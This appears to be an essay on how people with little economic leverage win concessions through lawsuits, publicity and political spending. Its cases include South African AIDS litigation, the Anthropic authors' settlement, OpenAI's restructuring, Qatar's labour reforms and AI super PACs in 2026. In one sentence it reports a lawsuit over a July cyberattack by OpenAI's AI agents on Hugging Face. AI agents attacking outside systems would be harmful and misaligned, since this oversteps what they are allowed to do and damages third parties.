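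The judges declined to supervise compliance with their order, so TAC did. When Mpumalanga province was slow to act, TAC began contempt of court proceedings. The order covered only the transmission of HIV from mother to child, and most adults with AIDS still had no treatment. TAC held a large march on Parliament in February 2003 and began a campaign of civil disobedience the next month. In August the cabinet asked for a national treatment plan, and public clinics began treating adults in 2004. A national survey in 2010 found that only 3.5% of babies born to mothers with HIV had the virus at four to eight weeks old. Without treatment, the figure would have been around a quarter.

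TAC can't take all the credit. Drug prices were falling, foreign aid was growing, South Africa's main union federation supported the campaign, and the government faced an election in 2004. Treatment also came too late for many people. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's failure to provide it between 2000 and 2005 caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Another South African case shows what can happen without such an organization. In 2000, Irene Grootboom and several hundred other homeless people persuaded the same court that the government's housing policy was unconstitutional because it did nothing for people in desperate need. Grootboom still had no proper house when she died in 2008. No comparable movement had pushed for the ruling to be carried out, but providing housing also costs far more than distributing a free drug.

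### What authors won from Anthropic

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers used an old legal right, copyright, to sue Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for copying their books without permission. In that case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the writers had almost no economic leverage, because Anthropic already had their books and it would barely have affected the company if they had stopped writing.

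American copyright law gave authors another way to hurt Anthropic. Owners of registered works can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, without proving that they lost any sales. The judge also allowed authors and publishers to sue as a class, and the case eventually covered about 482,000 books. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at $750 per book, or about $72 billion at $150,000 per book. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the possible damages in the hundreds of billions.

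In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, a kind of copying that needs no permission. But he found that Anthropic had broken the law by downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library. Anthropic faced a trial over the piracy that December and agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book. It must also destroy the pirated files (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*).

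The lawyers worked for a share of the winnings, so no foundation had to pay for this. The possible damages were large enough to attract the money to pursue them. Legal Newsline's *Judge gives final nod to $1.5B Anthropic settlement; Lawyers’ fees cut again* reports that the lawyers first sought 25% of the settlement and later 12.5%, but the court awarded them about 7%, or roughly $101.5 million. Lawyers would have much less reason to take a case for someone who had lost a $200 benefit, unless many such people could sue together or a sponsor paid.

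A new judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Claims covered about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The first payments are expected in the week of 23 November 2026 and would cover about 70% of each award, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that about 350 authors had opted out, some of whom hope to win more by suing separately.

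The payments compensate authors for piracy and do nothing for people who lose work to AI. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books and scanned them for training, which Alsup found lawful. Under his ruling, a company can buy one copy of a novel, train a model on it and owe the novelist nothing more, even if the model competes with her. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, which are still considering similar cases. So far, the authors have won a large sum for past copying but no continuing share of what AI companies earn.

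### Charities, attorneys general and OpenAI

The public had an even weaker claim on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Ordinary people usually cannot sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, but state attorneys general can. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

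OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, to approve its restructuring. Fortune reported that it had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank. Either attorney general could therefore cost OpenAI billions of dollars by delaying a decision.

A coalition of Californian foundations, charities and labour groups tried to use this power. It wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2025, and more than fifty organizations signed a formal petition in April. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relied on the rule that a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose. It cited the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became businesses and Californian regulators made them transfer the value of their charitable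 assets to independent foundations. The coalition wanted OpenAI to do the same. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

By then OpenAI had dropped its original plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI (2026), describes itself as "one of the driving forces" behind the investigation that led to this change. It may have helped, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, before the coalition's first request. Former employees and OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk also opposed the plan. The attorneys general probably had more influence than any outside group, because OpenAI needed their consent.

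In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised plan. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors, and lets a safety committee stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes. But the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board can decide to give them up.

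The coalition did not get an independent foundation. The nonprofit has kept a 26% stake in the company, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the two boards as largely overlapping. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but an analysis by someone outside OpenAI is not the same as a published valuation that others can check.

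California also had its own reasons to be accommodating. In the memorandum, OpenAI cites the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year it brings to the state and promises to keep its headquarters there. This gives the company some economic leverage over the official who is supposed to protect the public.

Bonta has nevertheless kept pressing OpenAI. In May 2026 the coalition asked him to reopen the agreement. One year after the deal, critics of the company gave it a poor grade in *OpenAI Report Card*, but conceded that it had met the minimum requirement on board members. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*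 (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory faces.

The new suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than charity law, so it doesn't test the 2025 agreement. But it shows that an official with several legal powers can keep acting after one dispute ends. The coalition can petition him and Californians can vote him out, but neither can make him sue.

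### What if lawmakers change the law?

A legislature can often take away the right a case depends on. Congress could reduce copyright damages for future cases, or make it lawful to train AI on any copy of a book, and later authors would have much less to bargain with. State legislatures could narrow their attorneys general's powers over charities. A company with enough money might find it cheaper to lobby for such changes than to keep settling lawsuits.

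American welfare law shows how completely legal protection can be lost. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials had to give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. The ruling protected recipients from arbitrary treatment while a programme existed, but it could not stop Congress from abolishing Aid to Families with Dependent Children in 1996. That year Congress also restricted what federally funded legal aid lawyers could do for the poor.

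Constitutional rights are harder to remove than statutory ones. In South Africa, amending the right to health care would require the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. But lawmakers can leave a right in place and abolish the service it applies to. In 1959, officials in Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed all the county's public schools to avoid integrating them. White families set up private schools with help from public money, while most black children in the county had little or no formal schooling. The Supreme Court ruled against the county in 1964, after some of those children had missed five years of school.

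## When does publicity make a state or a firm change course?

When lawmakers have abolished a right, or never granted it, advocates can still tell the public what a government or company is doing. Publicity works by reaching people the government or company depends on and giving them a reason to act, as the television pictures of Willowbrook did with New York's voters and officials. These people may be voters, customers, investors, judges or other governments, and they can punish inaction by taking away things like office, sales or loans. Without that threat, a minister can read a damning report and leave the policy unchanged.

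A sponsor who pays for an investigation needs to know who will hear about it and what the target would lose if those people were angry. Better reporting won't help if the target would lose nothing.

### Borrowing someone else's leverage

The best-known account of third-party leverage is the "boomerang", which the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes it, local activists whose own government blocks them take their case to international organizations. Those organizations rally foreign governments or international institutions, which then put pressure on the government that blocked the activists.

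Argentina under military rule is one of Keck and Sikkink's main examples. The junta that seized power in 1976 kidnapped and killed thousands of people, and their relatives could do almost nothing to hurt the junta. Argentine groups passed evidence to Amnesty International and to officials in Washington, and the United States cut military aid and held up a large export loan. In 1978 the junta agreed to let a human rights commission of the Organization of American States visit, and the United States released the loan. Disappearances fell sharply around this time. The junta had also killed or driven out most of its opponents by then, so foreign pressure may not be the only reason for the decline, but the loan explains why the generals accepted a visit they had good reason to refuse.

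The activists supplied information, but it would have been much less useful without the leverage that the loan gave the United States. Like the leverage of aid donors, this leverage lasted only as long as the US government wanted to use it, and under the next president the United States became friendlier to the junta.

### Newspapers and food relief in India

Voters are the obvious audience for publicity in a democracy. The strongest evidence that voters can protect people with little economic leverage comes from India. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Besley and Burgess studied how 16 Indian state governments responded to crop failures and floods between 1958 and 1992. About half the population was poor then, and many families relied on the state when a harvest failed.

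Besley and Burgess start with a model of a politician who wants to be re-elected. Some politicians always help people in need and some never do, but an opportunist helps only if it wins votes. He chooses the amount of effort, e, that maximizes

P(e) × V − e,

where P(e) is his chance of re-election and V is what holding office is worth to him. Suppose that V is 100 and a relief programme would cost him 5. If few people hear about the programme and it raises his chance of winning by 2 percentage points, he gains 2 and doesn't bother. If newspapers spread the word and it raises his chance by 10 points, he gains 10 and sends the food. The hungry matter to him only as voters. He doesn't need their work or their taxes.

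To test the model, Besley and Burgess looked at how much subsidized grain each state distributed when food production fell, and how much it spent on disaster relief when floods damaged crops. They compared each state with itself over time because Kerala, for example, had by far the highest newspaper circulation and may have differed from Bihar in many other ways. They also controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

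In a state with the median newspaper circulation per person, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the same fall was associated with a 2.28% rise. States with more newspaper readers also spent more on relief after floods. Higher turnout at the previous election strengthened both responses, as did closer competition between parties, though the evidence for the latter was weaker. Richer states did not do more than poorer ones.

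Two further results make it less likely that relief improved because people were becoming better educated or more politically active, changes that could also have spread newspapers. First, only newspapers in regional languages had an effect, not those in English or Hindi. Regional papers cover local disasters and reach the people who suffer from them, whereas general social progress should have raised readership in every language. Second, Besley and Burgess used patterns of newspaper ownership to isolate differences in circulation unrelated to need, and the effect became larger. That method assumes that ownership affects relief only through circulation, which is debatable because a state where parties own many newspapers may also be governed differently.

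The result on regional languages is the most useful for a sponsor. A grant to a respected national newspaper might do little for people who can't read it and whose local officials don't fear it. But Besley and Burgess also found that food distribution and disaster relief were unrelated to a state's poverty rate, once they allowed for lasting differences between states. They interpret these programmes as protection against sudden shocks rather than as large-scale redistribution. Newspapers got state governments to distribute food after a bad harvest, which is a much smaller demand than a permanent income for people who can't find work.

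In Besley and Burgess's model, where elections are so weak that a politician is certain to win or certain to lose, his best choice is to do nothing, because helping people can't change his chances. A free press would then report a famine to readers who had no power to punish him for it. China, which had neither competitive elections nor a free press, suffered a famine between 1958 and 1961 that killed between 16.5 million and 29.5 million people, according to the research Besley and Burgess cite. Independent India has had no famine on that scale. Comparing two countries can't show whether the press or elections made the difference, but the comparison among Indian states suggests that each made the other more effective.

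### Does shaming governments reduce abuse?

When voters can't remove a government, advocates often appeal to the rest of the world. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) was the first global statistical test of whether governments treat people better after this "naming and shaming." It covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when Amnesty International published reports about a country, when *Newsweek* or *The Economist* wrote about its human rights, and when the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned it. Hafner-Burton then looked at political terror (killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and the denial of political rights, such as the right to vote in a fair election, in later years.

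Governments that came under criticism did not use less terror afterwards. Torture and disappearances became somewhat more common. Political rights tended to improve, but in the basic comparison the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Three years after the criticism, it was statistically clearer but amounted to only about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Democracies did not respond better than dictatorships, and countries that had ratified the relevant treaties did not respond better than those that had not.

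Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some governments can pass an election law more easily than they can control distant police officers or militias. Others reduce one abuse and increase another. Nigeria's dictator Sani Abacha held local elections in the 1990s, partly in response to foreign criticism, but had his security forces terrorize people to keep them from voting. In the exit-voice game, the penalty from foreign criticism may be large enough to make a ruler hold a nominal election, but not to make him give up the violence that keeps him in office.

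Hafner-Burton's results don't show that shaming governments causes terror. Activists may speak out when they see a crackdown coming, and a government might have killed even more people if nobody had been watching. She says her data can't rule this out. She also tried to correct for organizations choosing which countries to criticize, but warns that this correction was unreliable for terror.

Other researchers have found better results under particular conditions. Franklin examined seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995 and found that governments were less likely to repress protests after human rights criticism, especially if they had close economic ties with other countries. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a study by Amanda Murdie and David Davis of more than 400 activities by human rights organizations. They found that conditions improved when shaming was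 combined with human rights groups' work inside the country or with pressure from other governments and organizations, but that shaming alone was not enough.

These findings fit the boomerang model well, because foreign criticism worked better against governments that needed something from foreigners and in places where local people could keep collecting evidence and making demands. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found one way this pressure might work. After the UN commission condemned a country, the World Bank and other international lenders committed less money to it, although individual donor governments generally did not cut their aid.

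Matthew Krain found that killing during genocides and mass political murder became less severe after shaming, though Hafner-Burton's results would suggest little hope of that. Perpetrators of such killings may fear sanctions or military intervention in a way that ordinary police states do not. But the two studies also measured violence differently, and nobody has settled which difference explains the conflicting results.

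Snyder (2019) thinks social science offers "at best tenuous support" for relying on shaming. He particularly worries about backlash. People may hear criticism of their government as contempt for their nation, and rally round leaders they would otherwise have blamed. This risk is greatest when the critic is a foreign rival. A sponsor could reduce it by paying local organizations to criticize the government instead of sending foreigners to do it, though a hostile government can then call those organizations foreign agents.

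### How Qatar changed its labour laws

Migrant workers make up over 91% of Qatar's population, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Qatar* (2026). They have never had a vote there, and they could not join a union or lawfully strike. Under *kafala*, the sponsorship system used across the Gulf, a worker's right to live in the country depends on a particular employer. A 2009 Qatari law required workers to get that employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Many had borrowed heavily to pay recruiters, so they could not afford to be sent home.

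In December 2010 the football federation FIFA chose Qatar to host the 2022 World Cup. *The Kafala System and Migrant Workers' Rights in the Gulf Countries* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026) describes how journalists, unions and human rights organizations then documented unpaid wages, confiscated passports and deaths that officials attributed to "natural causes" without proper investigation. Similar abuses were common elsewhere in the Gulf, but the World Cup gave football supporters, sponsors and foreign politicians a reason to read about those in Qatar.

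Qatar also faced a legal complaint from unions abroad. In 2014, their delegates to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, accused it of breaking the international convention on forced labour. Such a complaint can lead to a commission of inquiry, the ILO's most serious kind of investigation. The ILO's governing body, which includes governments, employers and unions, postponed its decision on an inquiry for more than three years. In October 2017 Qatar agreed to a programme of reform under ILO guidance, and the following month the governing body closed the case.

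Qatar changed much of its labour law between 2017 and 2021, mostly after this agreement:

- In August 2017, shortly before the agreement, it passed its first law on domestic workers, covering their hours, leave and contracts.
- In 2018 it let most workers leave the country without their employer's permission, though many domestic workers had to wait longer.
- In August 2020 it abolished the rule that workers needed their employer's consent to change jobs.
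- In 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $274, for workers of every nationality.

Human Rights Watch, usually a severe critic of Qatar, acknowledged that the country's new rules on switching jobs were among the most important labour reforms the Gulf had seen.

The World Cup was probably not the only cause. Saudi Arabia and three other Arab countries began a blockade of Qatar in June 2017, four months before the agreement with the ILO, and Qatar needed allies. It also had commercial reasons to let workers move to employers who could use them better. But Qatar had denied the problem for years, as Amnesty International's *A Legacy in Jeopardy* (2023) notes, and it acted as the tournament approached and while an inquiry was still possible. Without the publicity, it probably would not have invited the ILO to open an office in Doha.

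Enforcement has been much weaker than the laws. Migrant workers in Qatar filed 34,425 complaints in a year, more than double the previous year's total, according to The Express Tribune's *Unpaid wages top Qatar migrant worker complaints* (2022). Most concerned unpaid wages, end-of-service benefits and annual leave. The increase was partly a good sign, because a new website had made it easier to complain. But Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the reforms had come too late or covered too little for many workers, and criticized FIFA for failing to compensate them or the families of those who died.

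Progress slowed further after the tournament. Sport & Rights Alliance's *Qatar*, which reports Amnesty's findings from a year later, says that most workers could leave the country freely and that officials had become better at enforcing limits on work in the heat. Changing jobs was harder. Human Rights Watch reports that workers in practice still need a signed letter from their old employer, and that those who leave a job without permission can face criminal charges for "absconding". Qatar has not raised the minimum wage since 2021. Construction clients, including government bodies, have paid up to a year late on contracts that required payment within 45 days, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch raises concern over unpaid labor in Qatar* (2025). Subcontractors without reserves then fail to pay their workers, some of whom strike despite the risk of arrest and deportation.

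This is roughly what one would expect from leverage that ends on a known date. Before the World Cup began in November 2022, Qatar risked its reputation worldwide and, in theory, the tournament itself. Afterwards FIFA had nothing left to withhold. In 2024 it gave the 2034 World Cup to Saudi Arabia, which relies on migrant workers under a similar system, so future hosts have little reason to think they will lose a tournament for mistreating workers. Other governments also have their own interests. Human Rights Watch says Britain's planned trade agreement with the Gulf states contains no explicit protection for human rights.

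Qatar was an easier case than a country that needed no human workers. Its builders, cleaners and drivers had no lawful way to withhold their work, but the country would have stopped functioning without them, and it still needs many of them to expand its gas industry. Qatar could therefore give workers more freedom and expect to benefit from keeping them. The most important reform, the freedom to change jobs, also has value only while employers want workers, and it would not help builders if machines did the building.

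### Eggs from hens without cages

Hens are even less able to defend themselves than Qatar's migrant workers. They can't bargain, vote, sue or know that anyone is campaigning for them, so everything they gain has to come through third parties. A standard American battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of office paper, and in 2015 over 90% of American laying hens lived in cages.

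Animal welfare groups usually campaign against the companies that buy eggs instead of the farms that produce them. Shoppers know McDonald's, which buys about two billion eggs a year in the United States, but few can name an egg farm. Campaigners first ask a company privately to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If it refuses, they publish secret footage from its suppliers' sheds, buy advertisements and protest outside its branches. Once the company agrees, the campaigners tell its competitors that they are falling behind. The farms then have to change because their largest customers demand it.

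McDonald's made its promise in September 2015, and most large American restaurant chains and supermarkets followed within about a year. In early 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to three groups that ran such campaigns. The pledges had already begun, but the grants helped the groups pursue more companies and later expand abroad. The researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns for chickens had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. The range is wide because nobody knows how many companies would have changed anyway, and the estimate doesn't measure how much better each of those years was.

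A pledge to switch to cage-free eggs costs a company nothing until it has to buy them. McDonald's finished its American switch about two years early, and the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of campaign groups, reported that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. That is an impressive rate for promises that no court would enforce, but it overstates the campaigns' success in two ways. It counts a small café chain and a giant supermarket equally, and it excludes companies that had set later deadlines. Walmart and Kroger, two of the largest American grocers, missed the 2025 deadline they set in 2016 for selling only cage-free eggs.

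The share of American laying hens kept without cages is therefore a better measure. It rose from under 10% in 2015 to more than 40% by 2025, or over 120 million of about 300 million birds. State laws account for part of the increase. In 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, and several other states passed similar laws. The leverage behind these laws also came from third parties, in this case voters rather than customers.

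Cage-free hens still live in crowded sheds, and most never go outdoors. Most of the world's roughly eight billion laying hens remain in cages. Farmers also kill more than 75 billion chickens a year for meat, over nine billion in the United States, and companies have been much slower to keep promises about how these birds live. Cost is a likely reason. Keeping hens without cages raises the cost of an egg by perhaps a third, but eggs are a small part of what a restaurant spends. Chicken is most of what some restaurants sell, and slower-growing breeds, which suffer less, are considerably more expensive to raise. Campaigners can make refusing more expensive for a company than switching to cage-free eggs, but it is much harder to make refusing more expensive than switching breeds.

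Farms also need hens, even though hens can't withhold their eggs. Male chicks of egg-laying breeds are closer to dispensable, because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries worldwide kill several billion of them a year, usually within a day of hatching. Germany banned the practice from 2022 after years of campaigning, and farmers there can now use machines that identify male eggs before they hatch. Publicity can therefore help even those who are useless to an industry, as long as voters care and an affordable alternative exists.

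### What if customers had no money?

Campaigns against companies rely on angry customers having money to spend elsewhere. Suppose a supermarket saves $10 million a year by buying from suppliers that mistreat their workers, and earns $15 million a year from customers who would leave over it. It would make more money by changing suppliers. If automation then halves what those customers can spend, losing them would cost only $7.5 million, and the supermarket would make more by ignoring them, even if they are as numerous and as angry as before.

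Publicity would still reach people who had kept their money, such as shareholders and well-paid professionals. The campaigns for hens show that customers will sometimes press a company on behalf of others who can do nothing for them in return. But people without incomes would then depend on what richer customers happened to notice and how much they were willing to pay. Supporting millions of households would cost those customers far more than a few extra cents per egg.

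Many companies would also be harder to pressure. A firm that sells computing power to other firms has no shops to picket. Campaigners could instead pressure its business customers, much as they pressure McDonald's to influence egg farms. That works only if the customers at the end of the chain have something to withhold. If they have no money, a business has little reason to pass their complaints back to its supplier.

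People who lived on a government income could still boycott companies, because a supermarket would value a customer's $50 whether it came from wages or from the state. They could not use their spending to put the same pressure on the government, which would supply their income and could cut it. Investors and foreign lenders might still have some leverage over the government, but they could well prefer lower payments.

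That leaves voters as the audience most likely to matter. The opportunistic politician in Besley and Burgess's model sends food to people who offer him only their votes, so he would have the same reason to help them if they had lost all their purchasing power. He would stop only if they no longer heard what he was doing or the election was no longer close enough for their votes to decide it.

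## Can money raised for the public match the money spent against it?

Money buys advertisements that can affect what voters hear about a politician. It can also affect how close an election is and help a candidate win a close race. Between elections, it pays for lobbyists, who talk to politicians directly. The owners of AI companies have far more money than people who lose their jobs to AI are likely ever to have, so a sponsor needs to know how often the richer side gets its way.

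### Does the richer side usually win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they had been working on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won about half the time, as one would expect if contributions made no difference. The side with more senior government officials among its allies won nearly 80% of the time.

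This doesn't mean money is harmless. Existing policy reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so a rich group may only need to defend it. Most sides were also coalitions of rich and poor organizations, which made the sides' resources less unequal. And the study could include only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, and few of those concerned the problems of the poor. A sponsor might therefore achieve more by getting a neglected problem considered than by outspending an opponent on a familiar one.

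*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is less encouraging. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which side the major interest groups took, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. When they analysed the three sets of views together, those of affluent people and interest groups were strongly related to what the government did, while those of middle-income people had almost no relation to it. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

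Critics have disputed the conclusion that ordinary people have no influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015) argued that when two groups' opinions are this similar, Gilens and Page's method can badly underestimate the influence of one of them.

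Gilens replied that people are not exercising influence when they get what they want only because richer people want it too. His reply matters more for an automated economy than for the period he studied, because people who own AI companies and people who live on state payments would probably disagree about taxes far more often than the two income groups in his data. The 185 disagreements between those groups are also a small sample. The middle-income Americans in the surveys also had economic leverage, since most of them worked and paid taxes.

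Donors do seem to get a hearing. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members who had given money to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior staff and members of Congress were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. But some officials would fix a problem if they knew about it, and people without money are less likely to get the chance to tell them.

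### The two AI networks in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were an unusual test because both sides of an argument about AI regulation were well funded. Both spent through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main donors. Public First wants stricter safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

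| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The amounts raised come from Scripps News (2026). The other figures come from a syndicated report on the business site NDTV Profit. That report's figure for Public First's spending came from Public First itself. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the report appeared.

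Other totals are much lower, mostly because they count different things. Tech Influence Watch, the writer Molly White's tracker, found that AI super PACs had spent $79 million, but it counted only House and Senate races. The two networks' own totals probably also include state races, running costs and transfers to other groups. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who wrote one of the most sweeping state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Some published totals are older. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) used the same tracker's August figure of $55.5 million.

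The $125 million is harder to explain. HR NEWS (2026) points out that it is Leading the Future's own figure for its whole network, whose main committee had reported raising only $50.3 million directly. If the network had raised $125 million and spent $54 million, it should have had about $70 million left, but Stan reports that it had just over $20 million. Some of the total may have been promises donors didn't keep, and some may have gone to the network's nonprofit arm, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

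Public First isn't fully transparent either. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), it received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors. About half of its money came from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a gift can still pay for lobbying and free other donors' money for campaigns.

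### Why a high win rate says little

Winning 41 of 48 races is weak evidence that a donor's money changed the results, because most American seats are safe for one party and a donor can raise its win rate by backing favourites. A group that supports 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 whose races could go either way will win about 44 of the 48 even if its money has no effect.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's analysis of federal records in late October found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The AI networks had copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed a win rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely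 favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent had backed candidates who lost.

Money may do more in primaries than in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) estimated from 49 field experiments that contacting voters in a general election has, on average, no effect on which candidate they choose. It also found that persuasion can work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. An article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported in mid-2026 that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Public First had lost only one of 11. Many of these candidates were probably ahead anyway. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana after his opponent got $877,000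 worth of super PAC advertisements, told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't compete with that kind of money. But he lost by 30 points, and the advertisements probably don't account for the whole margin.

Candidates may also take the help and ignore the donor. After Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds in Florida, he endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. In Grossman and Helpman's model, contributions depend on the policy a politician chooses, which is hard to arrange when donors have to spend the money before the election. Money spent on a sure winner may still get the donor a meeting later.

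### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races. The main exception was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First reportedly spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%.

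HR NEWS cites a lower figure for Public First, $13.2 million, based on federal filings. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher one, $19 million, because it includes every super PAC that supported Bores on AI safety grounds. On any of these counts, Bores's side spent more on the AI argument and lost.

The former mayor Michael Bloomberg also contributed $10 million to support Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made $18 million working against Bores, almost as much as the largest estimate of what AI safety groups spent for him. Lasher was also the favourite and had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman. Leading the Future's money may have helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he promised to pursue the same kind of regulation.

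Its donors may have cared more about other politicians. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If a legislator decided not to propose a bill because of what happened to Bores, that decision would not show up in any win rate. At least one legislator was not deterred. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, made AI super PAC money an issue in his state Senate campaign, and won his race. Reporters would have a much harder time finding legislators who quietly gave up.

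The attack on Bores also caused trouble for its sponsors. Brockman backed out of a second planned donation of $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Those employees had economic leverage over the company because it needs them and they could easily find work elsewhere. Most people who lost their jobs to its products would not have that leverage.

### Did voters punish the AI industry?

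Committees linked to the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. This was the network's largest expenditure on a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several other Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres or the technology industry.

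In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. That seems to conflict with a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited in June, in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. Opinion hardened during the year, which may explain part of the difference. People also tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name, while a list of 39 makes them weigh it against other issues.

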